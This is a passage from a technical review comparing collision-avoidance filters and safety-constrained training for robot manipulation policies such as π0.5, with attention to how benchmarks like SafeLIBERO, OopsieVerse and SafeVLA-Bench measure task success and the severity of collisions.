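The per-task results fit this explanation. In the translation-only setting, π0.5 hit the obstacle every time at Level I and never got the milk into the basket. With AEGIS, it avoided the obstacle in 39 episodes and completed the task in 37. Across the Object suite at Level I, AEGIS raised TSR from 36.5% to 84.0%. At Level II, where the obstacle stands farther from the target, AEGIS prevented even more collisions, but TSR rose only from 71.0% to 76.5%.

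Some collisions hardly affect the task. When π0.5 had to put a bowl on the cabinet at Level I, it hit the obstacle in 88% of episodes and also succeeded in 88%. AEGIS eliminated the collisions, but success rose only to 92%.

On the chocolate pudding task, AEGIS raised success from 6% to 92%, although the robot still hit the obstacle in 68% of episodes. At least 30 of the 50 episodes therefore included both a collision and a success. A likely reason is that the filter turned hard knocks into nudges that left the pudding visible and within reach.

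### How filters make tasks fail

A policy learns from demonstrations that cover only part of the space the arm can reach. Hu and colleagues found that AEGIS sometimes steers the hand to places the training data rarely includes, such as high above the table. The policy may then behave erratically and never return to the target, even though the obstacle is no longer in the way. Hu and colleagues call this "safety-induced distribution shift".

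A filter can also stop the arm completely. Take one obstacle and a hand that only moves in straight lines, and let n be the direction pointing away from the obstacle. The smallest correction that satisfies the limit on approach speed is

u = u_policy + max(0, −αh − n·u_policy) n

where h is the remaining gap and α is the filter's gain. The correction acts only along n. If the policy commands a diagonal motion, the sideways part survives and the hand slides past. If the policy heads straight for the obstacle, there is no sideways part, and the hand slows down and stops in front of it. The policy may then repeat the same command until time runs out. AEGIS can adjust the direction n as it goes, so it won't always get stuck in this way, but it still checks only the next command.

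Filters differ in what they do when no command satisfies all the constraints. Park and colleagues' filter stops the hand, which protects CAR but may use up the episode's remaining time. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter carries out the policy's original command, which keeps the robot moving but may cause the collision it was meant to prevent. This choice alone could make two filters with identical geometry score differently on both CAR and task success.

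How a filter intervenes also matters. Some filters do nothing until the robot is about to become unsafe and then hand control to a separate safety policy. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) replaced this abrupt switch with gradual corrections. In a manipulation task on a real Franka arm, the share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose from 38% to 80%.

When the robot carries an object, some routes become too narrow if the filter protects the object as well as the arm. Wilkinson and colleagues saw failures in which the policy's next move was unsafe and only a longer plan would have found a way around. Grasping an object from a table is also awkward, because the object is already touching the table when the filter starts to protect it. Zhen and colleagues don't count the supporting surface as an obstacle, and the safety proof for their filter doesn't cover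 the transition from an empty hand to one holding an object.

Even so, protecting the held object seems to prevent more failures than the blocked routes cause. Wilkinson and colleagues tested their filter, VLPSA, with and without this protection. Adding it raised CAR from 76.7% to 91.2% and TSR from 52.2% to 55.5%. TSR didn't fall in any suite, and in the Long suite it rose from 43.8% to 53.0%.

A filter does the most harm when it protects the wrong location, because it can lower task success while preventing few collisions. Park and colleagues tested a filter that records the obstacle's position only once, at the start, in scenes where the obstacle then moves. In the Long suite, the filter lowered success from 63.5% to 44.5%, while the collision rate barely changed, from 82.0% to 80.5%. Agarwal and Raghunathan found a milder version of this problem with AEGIS when the obstacle slid 15 centimeters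 away. AEGIS reduced collisions from 53.0% to 40.2% of episodes but also reduced TSR from 65.4% to 53.7%, so the share of safe successes fell slightly, from 39.6% to 37.5%.

### Suites that gain and suites that lose

The averages over all 32 scenarios hide large differences between suites. The table shows π0.5's results in the full action space before and after adding a filter. The AEGIS results come from Hu and colleagues, and the VLPSA results from Wilkinson and colleagues.

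| Suite | AEGIS: CAR | AEGIS: TSR | VLPSA: CAR | VLPSA: TSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% → 68.0% | 59.3% → 68.5% | 20.8% → 89.8% | 57.8% → 72.2% |
| Goal | 20.0% → 76.5% | 60.0% → 82.8% | 27.8% → 86.8% | 49.8% → 57.8% |
| Object | 18.0% → 71.3% | 57.5% → 72.5% | 26.8% → 94.2% | 49.5% → 39.0% |
| Long | 16.5% → 59.8% | 54.3% → 46.3% | 17.0% → 94.0% | 39.5% → 53.0% |

Both filters raise average TSR, but each lowers it in one suite. AEGIS loses 8 points in the Long suite, and VLPSA loses 10.5 points in the Object suite. Each filter raises TSR in the suite where the other lowers it, so the loss depends on how the filter interacts with the tasks, not on the suite alone.

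VLPSA's loss in the Object suite likely arises before the grasp. VLPSA guards the whole arm against everything except the correct target, so if the policy reaches for the wrong item, the filter keeps the arm away and the episode runs out of time. Protecting the held object doesn't explain the loss, since TSR was already down to 38.0% without that protection.

Most of the successes that disappeared in the Object episodes had involved a collision. The share of episodes with both a success and a collision fell from about 29% to under 1%, while the safe success rate (SSR) rose from 20.8% to 38.2%. But the share in which the robot avoided a collision and still failed rose from 6% without a filter to 56% with one.

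AEGIS's reduction in task success in the Long suite is less certain, because the unfiltered result varies between tests. With AEGIS, π0.5 completed a similar share of Long episodes in all three tests: 46.3% in Hu and colleagues' full-action test, 43.8% in their translation-only test and 45.0% in Wilkinson and colleagues' rerun. The unfiltered results were 54.3%, 35.8% and 39.5%, so AEGIS appears to lower success by 8.0 points in the first test and raise it by 8.0 and 5.5 points in the other two.

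Park and colleagues' fixed-obstacle filter, which resembles AEGIS, also didn't lower success in the Long suite when the obstacle was stationary. TSR was 52.8% without the filter and 54.3% with it. Both their filter and the AEGIS rerun received the obstacle's identity from the simulator, while the original AEGIS identified it from an image. Long scenes contain more objects that the robot needs to touch, so misidentified obstacles may explain part of the original loss, though nobody has tested this directly.

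### Keeping the target out of the obstacle list

A filter that guards against collisions with every object has to exempt the target, or the robot could never pick anything up. AEGIS avoids this problem by guarding against only one object, provided it picks the right one. Zhen and colleagues' filter exempts everything the robot may need to touch, so it won't stop the arm from crashing into the plate where it is supposed to put the bowl.

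Park and colleagues (whose filter is called KNOWS) get the exception from the policy itself. π0.5 is a transformer, a kind of neural network whose "attention heads" determine how much each part of the image influences the output. They found that one head concentrates on the object the policy is approaching, and later on the place where it will put that object. At every control step, their filter

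- adds up this head's attention to each object over the last several frames,
- divides by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't win automatically,
- exempts the top-scoring object if its lead is big enough, and treats all the others as obstacles.

If the lead is too small, the filter exempts nothing. The target then counts as an obstacle until the attention becomes clearer.

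The paper doesn't include a test without the exemption, so the exemption's effect on success is unknown. Success would presumably be close to zero without it, since the filter would keep the hand away from everything it needs to grasp. The published comparison is with the fixed-obstacle filter, which uses the true obstacle and never confuses it with the target. The compared results are averages over the four suites.

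| Filter | Static: collisions | Static: TSR | Static: SSR | Moving: collisions | Moving: TSR | Moving: SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 56.4% | 15.8% | 76.3% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| One fixed obstacle | 20.8% | 70.4% | 59.4% | 70.8% | 63.5% | 25.5% |
| Attention-guided | 27.4% | 69.3% | 56.8% | 26.9% | 69.1% | 55.8% |

The attention-guided filter is slightly worse on all three measures when the obstacle stands still, although it has to find the obstacles itself. It is far better when the obstacle moves. Part of that advantage comes from updating every object's position at each step, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of target contributes.

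The attention-guided filter does worst in the static Long scenes, where it lowers TSR from 52.8% to 42.0%. Unclear attention may be one reason. Park and colleagues recorded the policy's attention, without using it, in 80 Long episodes with the fixed-obstacle filter. Attention to the target early in the episode predicted success well. In a random pair of one successful and one failed episode, the successful one had the denser attention 89% of the time. When the policy loses track of its target, the attention-guided filter probably does too, and may then keep the robot away from the object it should pick up.

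Guarding against more objects can lower the safe success rate even when the filter correctly exempts the target. When Zhen and colleagues extended a hand-only filter from one obstacle to the whole scene, the rate fell by about 9 points, probably because rough shapes around many objects leave little free space between them. Their full filter, which uses closer-fitting shapes, avoided this loss.

### Correcting a motion while the policy generates it

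Most filters correct commands that the policy has already chosen. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* describes a method that intervenes earlier. π0.5 produces its actions by flow matching, which starts with random numbers and refines them in ten rounds into a batch of ten actions. After each round, the method adds up the planned movements to predict where the hand will be at each of the next ten control steps. It then checks the clearance B at every predicted position, where B is the distance to the obstacle minus a safety margin of 1 centimeter. The condition is

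B_j ≥ (1 − γ) B_{j−1}, with γ = 0.9

so the clearance may shrink by up to 90% from one step to the next but may not become negative. If the plan breaks this condition, the method makes the smallest change that repairs it and passes the result to the next round. The policy can then adapt the rest of the motion to the detour, and the hand can start to turn half a second before it reaches the obstacle.

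The new method's step-to-step limit is looser than that of AEGIS, whose settings allow the gap to shrink by about half per control step. Its advantage would so have to come from looking ahead, the extra margin or letting the policy adapt.

The paper reports higher TSR than AEGIS in all four suites, by 3.5 points in Spatial, 5.5 in Object, 12 in Goal and 33 in Long (76.8% compared with 43.8%). CAR in Long is also slightly higher, at 82.5% compared with 79.6%. The authors' explanation is that a long task brings the arm near the obstacle several times, and each after-the-fact correction pushes the policy a little further from familiar states.

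However, the robot had more time than in the AEGIS tests. Its episodes in the Object suite averaged 305.6 steps, above SafeLIBERO's limit of 300, and those in the Level II milk task averaged 484.3. In the Long suite, two of the eight scenarios averaged more than the usual limit of 550. Some of the additional successes may therefore have come after an AEGIS episode would have timed out.

The AEGIS and π0.5 figures in the comparison also match Hu and colleagues' translation-only results, in which π0.5 does especially badly on Long tasks. The new method probably benefits from access to exact obstacle positions. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), learned filters with exact obstacle positions completed more tasks than those without, at similar or lower collision rates.

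Exact positions alone are unlikely to explain the lead in the Long suite. AEGIS completed 45.0% of Long episodes when Wilkinson and colleagues gave it the correct obstacle, and Park and colleagues' similar filter completed 54.3%, both far below 76.8%. The rest of the lead could come from intervening during generation or from the longer time limit. A rerun with the standard limit would help separate these two explanations.

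The new method doesn't always improve both measures. In the milk task at Level I, its success rate was 96%, compared with 74% for AEGIS, but its CAR was only 46%, compared with 78% for AEGIS. Its authors suspect that the simplified shapes it uses underestimate how much room some objects need.

### Training under a collision budget

*SafeDojo* changes the policy itself. It starts with a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on collision-free demonstrations, then trains it further by trial and error. The trials take place in a video model that predicts what the cameras would see after each batch of eight actions, so the robot can make mistakes without breaking anything.

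For each starting image, the policy proposes 16 attempts. One network scores the predicted images for progress on the task, and another estimates the probability of contact at every step. An attempt's safety cost, c, is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. The training procedure compares the 16 attempts with one another and favors those with a high value of

A_reward − η A_cost

where A_reward and A_cost show how far an attempt is above or below the group's average, and η is the weight on safety. After each update, the weight rises if the group's average cost is above the budget d, which is 0.2, and falls if it is below:

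η_new = max(0, η + 0.05 × (average c − d))

As a hypothetical example, if an attempt with a collision had a cost of 0.9 and a clean one had a cost of 0.05, the average cost would reach a budget of 0.2 when about 18% of attempts involved a collision. Training would get stricter above that share and more lenient below it. With a budget of 0.1, the threshold would be about 6%. A lower budget should therefore produce a more cautious policy, which may complete fewer tasks.

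The budget had limited influence, and the starting weight may have shaped the result more. At the checkpoint the developers selected, the average predicted cost was 0.101, well below the budget of 0.2. At that cost, the weight falls by only about 0.005 per update. Training lasted 20 to 100 updates, so a weight that starts at 0.6 could still be 0.5 after a 20-update run.

The table compares SafeDojo with its starting policy and three other training methods. PPO and WMPO reward only task success, while SafeVLA also penalizes unsafe behavior. The CAR figures are averages of the published per-task results, with 800 episodes for each method at each level.

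| Method | Level I: TSR | Level I: CAR | Level I: SSR | Level II: TSR | Level II: CAR | Level II: SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 52.1% | 63.9% | 39.0% | 52.1% | 70.6% | 43.4% |
| PPO | 54.1% | 61.4% | 39.9% | 52.1% | 70.4% | 43.3% |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 64.4% | 44.9% | 55.8% | 68.3% | 46.1% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 71.3% | 45.0% | 56.5% | 75.9% | 49.5% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 72.8% | 53.3% | 57.0% | 73.8% | 49.6% |

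At Level I, SafeDojo improved on the starting policy in all three measures. WMPO raised TSR by 8.5 points with almost no change in CAR, so better task performance didn't automatically make the robot safer. SafeDojo's gains were smaller at Level II, whose scenes weren't used in training.

Results for individual suites again differ from the average. In the Spatial suite at Level I, TSR rose from 29.5% to 59.5%, and CAR rose by 20 points. In the Goal suite, CAR rose from 83.5% to 88.5%, while TSR fell from 83.5% to 80.0%. In the Long suite, average TSR, CAR and SSR were identical before and after training. One plausible reason is that errors in the predicted video build up over long tasks, a limitation the developers acknowledge.

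In 50 trials per method on real Franka arms, SafeDojo completed the task in 76% of trials, and in 70% of all trials it did so without touching the obstacle. WoVR, which trains in a video model without a safety penalty, completed the task in 66% of trials, but in only 22% of all trials did it also avoid the obstacle.

*SafeVLA* reports a much larger safety gain in its own tests, cutting accumulated safety cost by 83.58% and improving task success by 3.85% compared with the best earlier method. Accumulated cost adds up all violations, so it can fall sharply even if many episodes still contain a violation. On SafeLIBERO's Level I, SafeVLA lowered the share of episodes with a collision by only about a fifth compared with the starting policy.

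### One result is one point on a curve

Every filter has settings that make it more or less cautious. AEGIS's ellipsoid around the hand extends 6, 12 and 11 centimeters from its center along the three axes. A larger ellipsoid would prevent more collisions, but it might stop the hand from reaching a target beside an obstacle. Adding a safety margin has a similar effect.

The gain α determines when the filter starts to brake. With AEGIS's gain of 10, a hand moving straight at the obstacle slows down only over the last 2 centimeters, but with a gain of 2 it would slow down over the last 10 centimeters. The lower gain leaves more room for errors in the obstacle's estimated position but slows work near the obstacle.

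Each setting produces a pair of CAR and TSR values, and these pairs form a curve. TSR probably rises with CAR at first, because preventing the worst collisions also prevents failures. Beyond some point, more caution mostly blocks useful motion, and TSR falls. A published result is only one point on this curve, so the same method could look safer or more capable with different settings.

No published study appears to vary a filter's margin or gain on SafeLIBERO. The closest is *SafeDojo*, which tests starting weights on one Level I task with a bowl and a plate.

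| Starting weight | TSR | SSR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

Both rates rise and then fall, as expected if too little and too much caution both hurt. But this is a single task, and the developers don't report CAR for each weight, so it's unclear whether the heaviest weight reduced collisions. It may simply have disrupted training.

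Researchers working on other robots have compared methods over a wider range. *Layered Safety* (Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues, 2026) compares one-stage and two-stage filters using a Pareto analysis, which looks for settings where no alternative is better on one measure without being worse on another. The researchers also tested the filters on legged robots.

To compare two manipulation filters in this way, researchers would run each one at several settings and compare success at the same collision rate. Suppose filter A completes 68% of tasks with collisions in 30% of episodes at one setting, and 60% with collisions in 15% at another. Filter B completes 63% with collisions in 20%. A straight line between A's two results gives 62.7% success at B's 20% collision rate, so the filters are about equally good. This comparison is fair because A can reach any point on the line by choosing randomly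 between its two settings before each episode.

Each method has only one published point, but two methods can still be compared when they match on one measure. SafeDojo and SafeVLA have nearly the same CAR at Level I (72.8% and 71.3%), but SafeDojo's TSR is 10 points higher. At Level II they have nearly the same TSR and SafeVLA has slightly fewer collisions, so SafeDojo's advantage is clear only in the kind of scene it trained on.

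Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with moving obstacles provide two more near matches, between AEGIS and the joint-torque filter OSCBF.

| Obstacle's movement | Filter | Collisions | TSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides 15 cm and stops | AEGIS | 40.2% | 53.7% |
| Slides 15 cm and stops | OSCBF | 41.8% | 64.9% |
| Slides 5 cm and stops | AEGIS | 42.5% | 58.2% |
| Slides 5 cm and stops | OSCBF | 57.7% | 58.7% |

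Whether the OSCBF or AEGIS filter is better depends on how far the obstacle moves. When it slides 15 centimeters, the collision rates are similar, but OSCBF's success rate is 11 percentage points higher. When it slides 5 centimeters, the success rates are similar, but AEGIS's collision rate is 15 percentage points lower.

Any robot can reduce its collision rate by refusing to start some episodes. So when two methods differ in both collision rate and task success, the more cautious one should at least complete more tasks than the other would if it refused enough episodes to match the lower collision rate. In Wilkinson and colleagues' Object tests, π0.5 without a filter collided in 73.2% of episodes and completed 49.5%. To match VLPSA's collision rate of 5.8%, it could attempt only about 8% of episodes and would complete about 4% of all tasks. AEGIS, with collisions in 26.5% of episodes and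 a TSR of 68.2%, would complete about 15% at that collision rate. VLPSA completed 39.0%, well above both figures, even though Object was its worst suite. AEGIS might do better than 15% with a larger margin, but finding out would require running it at more than one setting.

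## How severe a violation is

Comparing two filters by their collision rates treats all collisions as equally bad. SafeLIBERO counts a nudge of about a millimeter and a smashed bottle as one collision each. A filter that turned every smash into a nudge would prevent nearly all the damage without changing the collision rate.

Other benchmarks grade violations, but their grades can conflict. The table applies four grades to invented episodes in which a robot touches a wine bottle. SafeLIBERO would record one collision in every row.

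| Event | Peak displacement | Steps in contact | Worst depth (0 to 1) | Health lost (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forearm brushes the bottle with 20 N | 2 mm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The forearm leans on it with 10 N for five seconds | 3 mm | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| The gripper wedges it against a wall for a second, with 60 N from each side | 3 mm | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| The forearm hits it with 150 N and it falls and rolls away | 300 mm | 1 | 1 | 100 |

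The last two columns use the formulas of SafeVLA-Bench and OopsieVerse, two benchmarks from 2026. All four grades put the first event at or near the bottom, but they differ on the second and third.

### Distance, time and accumulated cost

Peak displacement is the easiest measure of severity to record, and Agarwal and Raghunathan used it in their recount, with a threshold of 10 mm. It distinguishes a wobble from a fall. But the same blow moves an empty carton much farther than a full moka pot, and a robot can crush a glass without moving it.

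Contact time doesn't measure force, but it does measure how long contact lasts, which collision rates leave out. In *SafeDojo*'s tests, on the Level I task of moving a bowl from the cabinet to a plate, the AEGIS filter lowered the share of episodes with a collision from 76% to 34%, but average contact time over all episodes rose from 21.7 to 47.7 steps. Dividing these averages by the collision rates gives about 29 steps of contact per collision episode without the filter and 140 with it. One possible reason is that the filter holds the hand back while an unprotected part of the arm rests against the obstacle.

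Across all 16 Level I tasks, AEGIS collided in 18.5% of episodes and the policy trained with SafeDojo in about 27%. Their average contact times were almost the same, at 10.8 and 10.6 steps. SafeDojo's policy therefore hit the obstacle more often but stayed in contact for less time when it did.

Accumulated cost, which SafeVLA uses in training, can include several kinds of violation. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeVLA's goal as getting the most task reward while keeping each kind of cost within a budget:

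maximize E[Σ γᵗ r(t)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cⱼ(t)] ≤ dⱼ for every j

Here r(t) is the task reward at step t, cⱼ(t) is the cost of the jth kind of violation, dⱼ is its budget, and γ is a discount factor that can give later steps less weight. SafeVLA's tests take place in simulated homes. *ShieldVLA* (2026) lists the hazards in these homes as corners, blind spots, fragile collections, critical points and dangerous equipment. According to Fan and colleagues, the 2025 benchmark VLA-Arena also adds up a cost along the robot's path.

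A sum of costs reflects severity only if the cost of each step does. If every step of contact has a cost of 1, the total measures only contact time, so smashing a bottle in one step adds less to the total than leaning on it for five seconds. The budget also limits only the average cost per episode. Over ten episodes, a budget of 5 allows a cost of 5 in each, or a cost of 50 in one and zero in the other nine.

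### Object health

To grade damage directly, a benchmark needs a measure of how fragile each object is. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot and every object a health value that starts at 100 and can only fall. An object with several parts has the health of its most damaged part. OopsieVerse has 32 household tasks, 15 in RoboCasa, a kitchen simulation that runs on MuJoCo, and 17 in the simulator OmniGibson.

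At every physics step, the software splits the contact forces on a part into those along the direction in which the part is accelerating (F∥) and those across it (F⊥). Forces along that direction suggest an impact, and forces across it suggest squeezing or steady pressure. The software adds up the sizes of the forces, so two fingers that squeeze an egg from opposite sides don't cancel out. The health lost in that step is

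damage = Λ × max(0, αF∥ + βF⊥ − E)

where E is the load the object can bear, Λ is the health lost per newton above it, and α and β set how much impacts and steady pressure matter. The developers chose all four values by hand for each object. These are the consequences for five objects, if the whole force comes from an impact:

| Object | Damage begins above | All health is gone in one step at |
|---|---|---|
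| Wineglass | 15 N | 16 N |
| Beer bottle | 15 N | 16 N |
| Wine bottle | 50 N | 51 N |
| Plate | 50 N | 60 N |
| Coffee cup | 150 N | 250 N |

For glass, the 0-to-100 scale is close to a yes-or-no test, because one more newton of force can take a wineglass from intact to destroyed. That is realistic for brittle objects, but it is less clear why a beer bottle should break at less than a third of the force that breaks a wine bottle. Balaji and colleagues call the values an editable approximation and acknowledge that the computed damage may differ from real damage.

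The result also depends on the simulator's step length. The formula subtracts damage at every step without multiplying by the step's duration, so a steady squeeze removes twice as much health if the simulator takes twice as many steps per second.

Heat and liquids work the same way, but only in OmniGibson. For example, a laptop tolerates 20 simulated droplets and then loses 5 points per step for each additional droplet.

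Balaji and colleagues ran Nvidia's GR00T on eight tasks without further training. These are six of them:

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the microwave door (OmniGibson) | 92% | 4% | 33.6 |
| Ignite wood (OmniGibson) | 60% | 0% | 8.0 |
| Open a door (RoboCasa) | 92% | 32% | 50.7 |
| Turn on the microwave (RoboCasa) | 92% | 12% | 41.5 |
| Turn on the stove (RoboCasa) | 88% | 8% | 21.9 (printed as 0.2192) |
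| Move an item to the microwave (RoboCasa) | 20% | 20% | 29.3 |

The printed stove figure must be on a scale from 0 to 1, because average health can't be below 8 out of 100 if 8% of episodes ended without any damage. The completion rates are all multiples of 4%, which fits 25 episodes per task but not the 30 that the paper mentions.

The last row shows why average health is useful alongside the safe success rate. All of GR00T's successes there were free of damage, so its unsafe success rate is zero. But those successes, 20% of episodes, contribute 20 points to the average health of 29.3, so the failed episodes averaged only about 12.

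Damage to the robot also counts, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that anything in the kitchen broke. For the microwave button, Balaji and colleagues anticipate compression damage to the microwave or the robot. With their settings, a steady load of 100 N on the arm reduces the arm's health by 6 points per step, and it runs out in 17 steps.

OopsieVerse also uses two definitions of a safe completion. The comparison of GR00T's tasks requires no damage, while the experiments on training new policies require every object's health to stay above 95. A scratch that lowers an object's health by 3 points makes an episode unsafe under the first definition but safe under the second.

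A graded penalty during training can teach a policy to avoid damage that the goal condition doesn't count. Balaji and colleagues trained a robot to put down a plate. When they rewarded only progress toward the target, the robot learned to drop the plate, because that was the quickest way to get it down. With a penalty for damage, it put the plate down safely in more than 80% of episodes, compared with almost none before.

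Setting the values by hand limits how widely this approach can be used, and Balaji and colleagues suggest that AI models could estimate them. Kiemel, Öztop and Asfour tested a related idea in *Damage Risk Quantification for Robot Collisions Using Vision-Language Models*. They had several models rate the risk of damage from 0 to 10 in 100 images of objects or substances about to collide with a robot. The ratings were plausible but varied between models, so a benchmark would have to keep using the same model to keep its scores comparable.

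### SafeVLA-Bench's eight rules

Fan and colleagues' SafeVLA-Bench (unrelated to the training method SafeVLA) scores logs of ordinary LIBERO and RoboCasa episodes against eight rules. Each rule has a limit and a higher value, the anchor, at which a violation counts as fully severe. Both are the same for all objects.

| What the rule limits | Limit | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Force between the arm and furniture | 200 N | 400 N |
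| Force between a held object and furniture | 200 N | 400 N |
| Largest force in any contact | 200 N | 400 N |
| Movement of objects the robot shouldn't handle | 5 mm | 10 mm |
| Tilt of a held object during transport | 15° | 30° |
| Downward slip of a held object | 2 cm | 5 cm |
| Torque at any joint | 87 N·m | 174 N·m |
| Contact of the arm with itself | None allowed | Any contact |

Fan and colleagues set the limits before testing any policy. The torque limit comes from the Franka arm's data sheet, and the tilt limit is a cautious estimate of when a cup would spill.

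Some tasks require movements that a rule would otherwise forbid. A wine bottle has to tilt about 60 degrees to go into its rack, and a drawer has to move to open. Each task therefore has tags that describe the available data, the kind of motion and the object. A rule applies only if the task has all the tags the rule requires and none that exclude it. For example, an empty bowl is tagged "non-spillable", so the tilt rule doesn't apply. Between three and seven rules apply to each task.

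The tags apply to whole episodes, so some violations go uncounted. In the LIBERO task of turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it, the knob has to move, so the movement rule is off for the whole episode. A robot that knocks something over while carrying the pot isn't counted as breaking that rule. Fan and colleagues accept such misses to avoid false alarms.

### From newtons to a severity score

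For a measured value above its limit, the depth of the violation is

depth = min(1, (value − limit) ÷ (anchor − limit))

and for a value within the limit it is 0. A contact of 201 N therefore has a depth of (201 − 200) ÷ (400 − 200) = 0.005, and a contact of 300 N has a depth of 0.5. Everything from 400 N upward has a depth of 1. A plain safety rate treats 201 N and 300 N alike, although the second exceeds the limit by a hundred times as much.

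The Violation Severity Index (VSI) is the average of each episode's deepest violation, with safe episodes counted as zero. It therefore equals the share of unsafe episodes multiplied by their average depth. With π0.5 on LIBERO, 22.4% of episodes were unsafe and the VSI was 0.147, so the average depth of an unsafe episode was about 0.66.

The score distinguishes violations only between the limit and the anchor, and any violation at or beyond the anchor gets the maximum depth of 1. An object that slides 1 centimeter therefore scores the same as one that flies off the table. About 40% of the unsafe successes on LIBERO have this maximum score, compared with 18% on RoboCasa. Because only the deepest violation counts, an episode with five smashed glasses scores the same as an episode with one.

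Violations of the same depth can also do different amounts of harm under different rules. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this, but it still affects their rankings. OpenVLA-7B and π0.5 were almost equally safe on LIBERO, with 77.4% and 77.6% of episodes within the rules. OpenVLA-7B had the higher VSI, 0.174, only because an episode automatically scores 1 if the arm touches itself, however lightly. This happened in 7.1% of its episodes, which contribute 0.071 to its VSI. Its other episodes contribute only 0.103, while π0.5's other episodes contribute 0.146.

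### Results on tables and in kitchens

The gap between success and safety on LIBERO is widest in the Goal suite, where the 18 policies succeeded in 94.7% of episodes on average but followed the rules in only 68.3%. The 15 most successful policies broke a rule in 18% to 28% of episodes, many of them in this suite. No policy broke the rules limiting slip or torque in any LIBERO suite.

Fan and colleagues ran nine policies on 18 kinds of task in RoboCasa-365's kitchens, and between 38% and 56% of each policy's successes broke a rule. The most common violations were excessive contact force and, where the rule applied, tilting a held object. Among five policies tested on the same starting states, success ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of episodes within the rules stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranked first of the nine policies on success but sixth on safety.

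A policy can also rank best on frequency and worst on severity. In the kitchens, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes, 12.3% of all episodes, but the highest VSI, 0.318. It succeeded in only 32.4% of episodes, which limited how many could be unsafe successes, and most of its violations happened in failed episodes.

OpenVLA-7B's unsafe success rate on LIBERO is also low mostly because the model fails more often than VLA-Adapter, the policy that followed the rules most often. The rate is 10.8% for OpenVLA-7B and 17.0% for VLA-Adapter. The share of successes that were unsafe is much closer, at 15.6% and 17.4%.

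### Why the correlation weakens within a suite

Across all suites, policies that succeed more often also tend to be safer. Fan and colleagues measure this with Kendall's τ, which is the share of all pairs of results in which the more successful result is also safer, minus the share in which it is less safe. Over 76 combinations of policy and suite, τ was 0.53.

Most of that agreement comes from differences between suites. Suppose policy A succeeds more often than policy B in every suite but is always less safe:

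| Suite | A: success | A: safety | B: success | B: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Hard | 48% | 46% | 44% | 48% |

In both suites, the more successful of the two policies is the less safe one. But every result from the easy suite is better on both measures than every result from the hard suite, so the measures give the same order for four of the six possible pairs, and τ is +0.33. τ is positive only because one suite is easier than the other.

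Fan and colleagues' data have the same structure, with policies doing much worse on both measures in RoboCasa than in LIBERO. Most pairs (78%) compare results from different suites. Within suites, τ falls to 0.34, so the more successful policy was also the safer one in about two thirds of pairs. The most successful policy was also the safest in only two of the five suites.

The correlation between skill and safety (τ = 0.34) may understate the true relationship. Most policies succeed in 93% to 98% of LIBERO episodes, and with 200 episodes per suite, chance can easily reverse the order of two policies that are one percentage point apart. These reversals push τ toward zero, so the weak correlation doesn't show that skill and safety are unrelated.

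### Moving the limits

Fan and colleagues rescored the same episodes under several sets of limits to check whether the results depended on the limits chosen.

| Limits | LIBERO: safe episodes | LIBERO: unsafe share of successes | RoboCasa: safe episodes | RoboCasa: unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 19.6% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Force 100 N | 60.9% | 37.2% | 26.3% | 71.1% |
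| Force 500 N | 87.0% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 25.5% |
| Movement 50 mm | 84.5% | 13.1% | 49.3% | 45.7% |
| Tilt 30° | 79.1% | 18.6% | 53.0% | 41.2% |
| Force 500 N, movement 50 mm, tilt 30°, torque 176 N·m | 94.9% | 2.4% | 81.8% | 19.0% |

The objection is right about the absolute rates, which depend on the limits chosen. Changing only the force limit moves the share of RoboCasa successes counted as unsafe between a quarter and almost three quarters. When every limit is relaxed, almost no LIBERO successes are unsafe, but about one in five RoboCasa successes still breaks a rule. The RoboCasa finding therefore holds up better than the LIBERO one under looser limits.

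Fan and colleagues reply that the rankings are more stable than the rates. Under six moderate changes, the new and original rankings of the policies agreed with an average τ of 0.84. However, in 33 of the 90 comparisons the change affected no scores, which guarantees perfect agreement. In the other 57, the average τ was 0.75, and the same policy ranked first before and after the change in 39.

First place is less stable than the overall ranking. When the force limit rose from 200 N to 500 N, first place on safety went to a different policy or became a tie in all five suites. This is unsurprising because the best policies are often only a few episodes apart, but it makes "the safest policy on SafeVLA-Bench" a weak claim.

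### Contact that a task may require

A second objection is that some tasks can't be done without breaking a rule. For each task, Fan and colleagues found the policy with the lowest share of unsafe successes. If even that share is high, the task itself may be the cause. The lowest share was at least 20% in 15 of 58 tasks. It was 100% for the RoboCasa task of moving an item from a drawer to the counter, so every success of every policy broke a rule. It was 89.5% for a knob-turning task in LIBERO's Goal suite and 57.1% for turning on RoboCasa's microwave.

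The knob task makes up a tenth of the Goal suite but accounts for roughly 9 of the suite's 32 percentage points of unsafe episodes. If turning the knob requires that much force in the simulator, those 9 points don't measure how careful the policies are.

But a rule that every current policy breaks may still be possible to follow. The best evidence comes from Fan and colleagues, who ran π0.5 eight times from each of 200 starting states in the Spatial suite. The policy completed the task in 1,577 of 1,600 episodes and broke a rule in 202 of those successes, almost always by moving another object. In 170 of those 202 cases, it also completed the task from the same starting state without breaking a rule, so the violation was avoidable.

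Fan and colleagues then trained the policy to prefer the safe successes over the unsafe ones. In new episodes, the share within the rules rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average over three training runs, while success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The experiment doesn't show whether the violation is necessary for the drawer or the knob, where the policy may be breaking a different rule. Running those tasks with a careful human operator would help, because a single success within the limits would prove that the violation isn't necessary.

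### How real the peak forces are

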